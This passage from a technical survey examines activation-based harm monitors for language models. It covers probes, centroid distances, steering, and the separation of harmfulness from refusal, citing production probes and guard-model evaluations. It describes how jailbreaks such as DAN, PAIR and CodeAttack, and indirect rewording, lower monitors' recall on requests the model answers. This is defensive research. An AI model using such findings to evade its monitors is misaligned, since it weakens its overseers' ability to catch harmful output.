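The third score raised the AUROC by about 0.015 on both sets. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the full monitor on DiaSafety is 0.684 to 0.743. The table also doesn't show separately how much subtracting the prompt and training on matched responses each help.

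A second experiment measured how early the monitor raised an alarm when the model received harmful requests. Across two models and two sets of requests, it raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 47% to 74% of requests, and 74% to 93% of those alarms came in the first eight tokens. Early alarms are useful, but this timing is also consistent with a score that mostly reflects the prompt. The experiment counts an alarm as a success even if the model goes on to refuse, so the text classifiers' lower rates may partly reflect refusals that they correctly didn't flag. The monitor's clearest advantage was speed, since it added 2.3% to generation time, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

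Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed an even simpler measurement, a linear probe on the average hidden state of the first five response tokens. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for the probe. The paper had reported high accuracy and a cosine near zero between the probe's weights and the refusal direction on most models, which would have suggested that the probe detected something other than refusal. The errors don't affect the results for Xu's detector, which uses the first eight response tokens, but those results mostly concern refusal.

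Mitra makes a theoretical argument that does not depend on its experiments. A defence that acts only when a hidden state lies outside a benign region at one layer will miss any attack whose hidden states stay inside that region. Checking at every token helps only if the states eventually leave it. This follows almost directly from the definition of such a defence, and it doesn't show how often real attacks stay inside the region.

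### Movement across layers and across tokens

Sim and Park found that movement adds little, while *TrajGuard* attributes its success to movement during the response. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different quantities. If $m_{\ell,t}$ is the margin at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the two kinds of movement are

$$m_{\ell+1,t} - m_{\ell,t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_{\ell,t+1} - m_{\ell,t}$$

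The first measurement is the change from one layer to the next at a single token, here the last token of the prompt. The text stays the same while the model processes it further. The second is the change from one token to the next at a single layer, after the model has added a token. If the margins at three successive response tokens are 2, 0 and −2 at every layer, the response moves steadily towards the unsafe side, but the margin does not change between layers.

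TrajGuard's score also measures position rather than change between tokens, although the rising scores show that position changes over time. It averages where recent tokens lie, so a response that starts in the malicious region and stays there triggers an alarm. As in Sim and Park's result, the signal comes from staying on the unsafe side.

Changes between tokens could still be informative. One test would be to shuffle the tokens' scores within each response and see whether detection gets worse. Akrout and colleagues' method predicts each token's vector from the one before, so it depends on order, but its results don't show how much the order contributes.

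### Probes in production

Two papers from January 2026 document how Anthropic and Google DeepMind screen real traffic with probes trained on hidden states. Neither paper describes distances to centroids, nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance as part of the company's system.

Anthropic's probe reads every layer at every token, in the prompt and the response. Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must judge each token as it arrives. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and labelling those first tokens as harmful would teach the probe to raise false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, then weight the error at each position by

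$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. In an otherwise harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

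Both changes and the use of more layers reduced the share of jailbreaks that got past the probe. With all layers, about 1.4% of some 7,000 attempts concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded. Sim and Park also found that combining layers helps, but they used prompts alone instead of full exchanges.

The probe's scores also correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. When an exchange reaches the second stage of the final system, the probe's score has a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier's score has a weight of 0.45. Human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against this system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier system of two text classifiers. With so few cases, the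 difference in rates is uncertain.

Google DeepMind's probes classify only prompts, and the published work concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues faced the problem that defeated Doda's maximum over tokens, on a much larger scale. Their long test prompts contained up to about a million tokens, most of them harmless code. In an average over 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens has a weight of about 0.01%. A maximum keeps the request visible but gives every harmless token a chance to cause a false alarm:

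| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum over single tokens, using an attention probe | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum over ten-token averages with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |

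Kramár and colleagues trained all five probes on short prompts. The last one, which they selected for further tests, nearly matched an attention probe trained on long prompts, which missed 1.3% and flagged 1.2%. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. Averaging over short windows keeps a brief harmful passage detectable while preventing a single token from determining the result, much like the smoothing in TrajGuard and in Anthropic's probe. These results informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. However, the selected probe missed 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise an attack, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when asked to judge the same prompts.

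Neither company published a comparison with distance features. With large labelled datasets, a trained probe can learn its own weights, so a formula based on centroids is less useful. Class means might still help on unfamiliar prompts, as they did on ToxicChat. Topic also remains a concern for trained probes, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

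## Experiments that alter the representations

A high AUROC shows only a correlation. The score rises with the label in the test data, perhaps because it tracks harm and perhaps because it tracks something that usually accompanies harm. An intervention changes the hidden state while the text stays the same. The usual method is the activation steering of Xu's pilot, which changes a hidden state $h$ to

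$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The later layers then run as normal. If the model refuses a request that it would otherwise have answered, the push caused the refusal. Researchers also need to try random vectors of the same length, because a large push in any direction can disrupt a model.

The outcome must come from later in the computation. At the layer where researchers add the vector, the difference between the squared distances to the safe and unsafe centroids changes by

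$$\Delta(h+\alpha v) - \Delta(h) = 2\alpha(\mu_U-\mu_S)^\top v$$

This follows from arithmetic, whatever the direction represents. The model's response or a guard model's classification is more informative because it depends on how later layers use the direction.

### Good classifiers that steer poorly

A direction can classify text well without changing the model's behaviour when added to a hidden state. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, plus some noise, and the second coordinate contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise and classifies perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to a harmless state produces an ordinary harmful one, but adding (1, −1) produces a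 gap of 2 between the coordinates, which never occurs with real text.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on real models with a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for covariance, as Mahalanobis distance does, and a very large one leaves the difference of means. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, across three models and ten layers, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than classification did in 59 of 60 cases. The covariance correction that improved prototype moderation may therefore make a direction less suitable for steering, although this study did not test harm.

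Two other studies found that the best direction for classification can differ from the best direction for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to directions with large effects on later computation. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and largely preserved detection. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which is about conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the classes scored only 0.156 for steering. An average of four probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight cases.

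A feature can still be a good detector despite this. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate is useful because it cancels noise. But the model may not use a direction that gives a high AUROC, and a direction may carry information even if steering along it fails.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the exceptions are needed to separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared these with two centroids, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. The closer centroid depended on the token:

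| Request | At the last token of the instruction | At the last formatting token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Mostly closer to refused harmful requests | Mostly closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Mostly closer to answered harmless requests | Mostly closer to refused harmful requests |

The hidden states grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal a few tokens later. Leaving out the formatting tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

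Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at each of the two tokens. On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals.

Refusal rates cannot show whether a push made the request seem harmful or triggered a refusal directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A model that represents the request as harmful should now agree instead of declining:

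| Direction added to a harmless request | Request alone | Request followed by the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Can refuse | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Tends to refuse | Mostly "No" |

The reverse test agreed. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests moved the answer towards "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

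This is good evidence that the two interventions do different things, but it does not completely isolate the effects of the directions. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens because it had little effect otherwise. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the choice of tokens.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a related separation between refusal and moral judgement. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo 3 7B lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its moral judgement score stayed at about 0.74. However, moral judgement differs from recognising harm, and this model's refusals depended partly on a harm direction.

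If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a distance that mixes them can be misleading. Suppose the first axis represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal. Refused harmful requests have their centroid at (3, 3), and answered harmless requests have theirs at (0, 0). A harmful request that the model answers might lie at (3, 0), and a harmless one that it refuses at (0, 3). Both are 3 units from each centroid, so these distances cannot distinguish them. The harmfulness coordinate alone classifies both correctly, but the refusal coordinate alone would label the answered request harmless and the refused one harmful.

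Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from this idea, uses the last token of the instruction. It caught 42% to 75% of jailbreaks that reworded a request persuasively, compared with 0% to 18% for Llama Guard 3. But its performance depended heavily on its reference set. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples (such as 50) from the relevant category raised this to between 83% and 95%.

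### Directions that are separate at one layer

One reason for this dependence is that different kinds of harm have different directions. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on similar topics to study 11 categories of harm. For each category, they computed the difference of means and removed the part along a general harm direction, leaving an orthogonal residual like the one described earlier for prompts and responses. They then added this residual to the representations of harmless requests.

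If the general direction contained all the information about harm, the residuals should not have made harmless requests seem harmful. Some did, and their effects on refusal did not match. Both examples are from Qwen2.5 7B:

| Residual added | Increase in answers that the request could cause harm | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

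Most residuals also made hidden states in later layers more similar to the general harm direction at those layers, and they did so more than random orthogonal directions. This can happen because later layers mix directions. For example, if the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), which is no longer orthogonal to (1, 0). Two directions can therefore be orthogonal at one layer and still affect the same later computation. A cosine near zero between a detector's weights and the refusal direction, such as Mitra's withdrawn result for early response tokens, would not show that the two are causally independent.

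### Harm and refusal while the model responds

The measurements by Zhao and colleagues stop before the response begins. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended both directions to the response, using the average hidden state of its first 32 tokens. Let $\bar h_H$, $\bar h_B$ and $\bar h_R$ be the means for harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. Apart from scaling to unit length, the directions are

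$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_H - \bar h_B, \qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \bar h_R - \bar h_H$$

To obtain harmful answers, Chua and colleagues removed the prompt-side refusal direction from the model. They then measured successful jailbreaks of three kinds. DAN asks the model to play a character, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack presents it as code. The table summarises the projections at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B:

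| Jailbreak | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Harmfulness in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Negative | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

For PAIR, the harm signal was absent at the end of the instruction but strong in the response. Responses to CodeAttack were separated from harmless ones, but their signal was weaker. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. The pattern in responses was similar on Qwen2.5 7B.

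The measurements show that some information about harmful content is present while a model complies, but "recognition" is a stronger claim. The harmful and harmless answers used to define the direction follow different prompts, so the direction may partly represent subject matter. The plots also show each kind of response at the token where its signal peaked, and someone running a detector could not identify that token in advance.

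The geometry gives another reason for caution. The cosine between the two response directions was 0.27 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen at layer 27. A positive cosine means that

$$(\bar h_H - \bar h_B)^\top \bar h_R > (\bar h_H - \bar h_B)^\top \bar h_H$$

On average, refusals projected further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers did. A detector using this projection could separate harmful answers from ordinary ones, but it would tend to rank refusals of harmful requests as even more harmful. The projection may reflect engagement with a harmful subject, whether or not the response gives harmful help. DAN and PAIR responses also scored high on the refusal direction, even though the model was complying.

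Chua and colleagues also used the directions in training. Their method, HARC, trains the model so that harmful inputs produce high projections onto both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and harmless inputs produce neither. If the two signals always occur together, a jailbreak should find it harder to suppress refusal alone. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to three kinds of jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 1:

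| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Same training without linking the directions | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Directions linked in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| Directions linked in the response | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| Directions linked in both | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Linking the directions made the models safer than refusal training alone. But linking them in the response as well as the prompt did not lower the average on either model, so the improvement is not evidence that the signal in the response was essential. The comparison also did not include a version that links random directions.

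### Detection on requests that a model answers

A detector is most useful when the model would otherwise give harmful help. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately on requests where the model gives such help. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Given eight attempts at each version, Gemma 4 31B answered at least once for 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

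Karne set every detector to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives the results for the indirect versions:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall when the model refused | Recall when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
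| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

All seven detectors did worse on the requests the model answered. The last three use Gemma's own hidden states, and their recall fell by about two-thirds. Of the seven, only Latent Guard compares a prompt with centroids.

The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

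Karne also projected Gemma's hidden states onto a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. For those 344 requests, the projection was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version than in the blunt one, although the intent was the same. The projection onto the refusal direction also fell, so a change in wording can lower both projections even if harmfulness and refusal are separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues argue. A detector that measures harmfulness can then miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

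### Explicit wording inside a guard model

To test whether wording alone could change a verdict, Karne steered Qwen3Guard without altering the text. The steering direction was the average change in hidden states from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, computed on half of the requests. Karne added it at eight layers while the guard processed indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered.

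There were three comparisons. One used the same direction with its component along the guard's harm direction removed. Another computed the change from indirect to blunt wording on 450 harmless requests, and the third used random directions. A strength of 1 equals the average change from indirect to blunt. The table gives the share of requests flagged:

| Strength | Blunt wording | Blunt wording, harm component removed | Blunt wording, from harmless text | Random |
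|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The direction learned from harmless text had nearly the same effect as the one learned from harmful requests. At a strength of 0.5, it also raised the guard's projection onto its harm direction by 2.5 standard deviations, about as much as the original direction did. The harm direction therefore seems to represent explicit wording as well as harm. Much of the effect remained after the harm direction was removed, so the guard's verdict also depends on wording in ways that don't involve this direction.

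Karne cautions that the result comes from one guard and one intervention. Removing a single harm direction does not rule out information about harm elsewhere in the representations, and the residuals found by Park and colleagues are an example. The steering test used only harmful requests, so it does not show whether the same steering would make Qwen3Guard flag harmless ones.

When Karne trained the guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of the harmful requests, recall on new indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. But the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, though recall fell to 89%. The guard had apparently learned from the harmful examples alone to treat indirect wording as unsafe.

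### What closeness to an unsafe region can mean

The same problem can arise when a detector measures distances from a reference set. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests cover the same topics, but the model refuses the harmful ones more often and their wording is more explicit. The earlier additive model of the difference between centroids then gains a term for explicit wording:

$$\mu_U - \mu_S = v_{\text{harm}} + \rho\,v_{\text{ref}} + \delta\,v_{\text{blunt}}$$

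where $\rho$ is the difference in refusal rates and $\delta$ is the difference in explicitness. A request may be close to the unsafe centroid because of any of the three terms. For responses, the refusal term is usually negative, which fits the result of Xu's pilot, where a push towards the safe responses mainly produced refusals.

Different comparisons separate different terms:

| Comparison | What it helps to separate |
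|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses | Harm in the request from refusal |
| Indirect and blunt versions of the same request | Harmful intent from explicit wording |
| Safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, with no refusals | Harm in the response from topic and refusal |

Latent Guard does fairly well on the first comparison but poorly on the second, where it flagged 87% of bluntly worded requests but 44% of indirectly worded ones. Kadadekar's audit included few refusals and comes close to the third comparison, but it did not fully control for style. A detector of harmful responses would need to pass the third comparison with explicitness also matched, and no distance feature described here has been tested that way.
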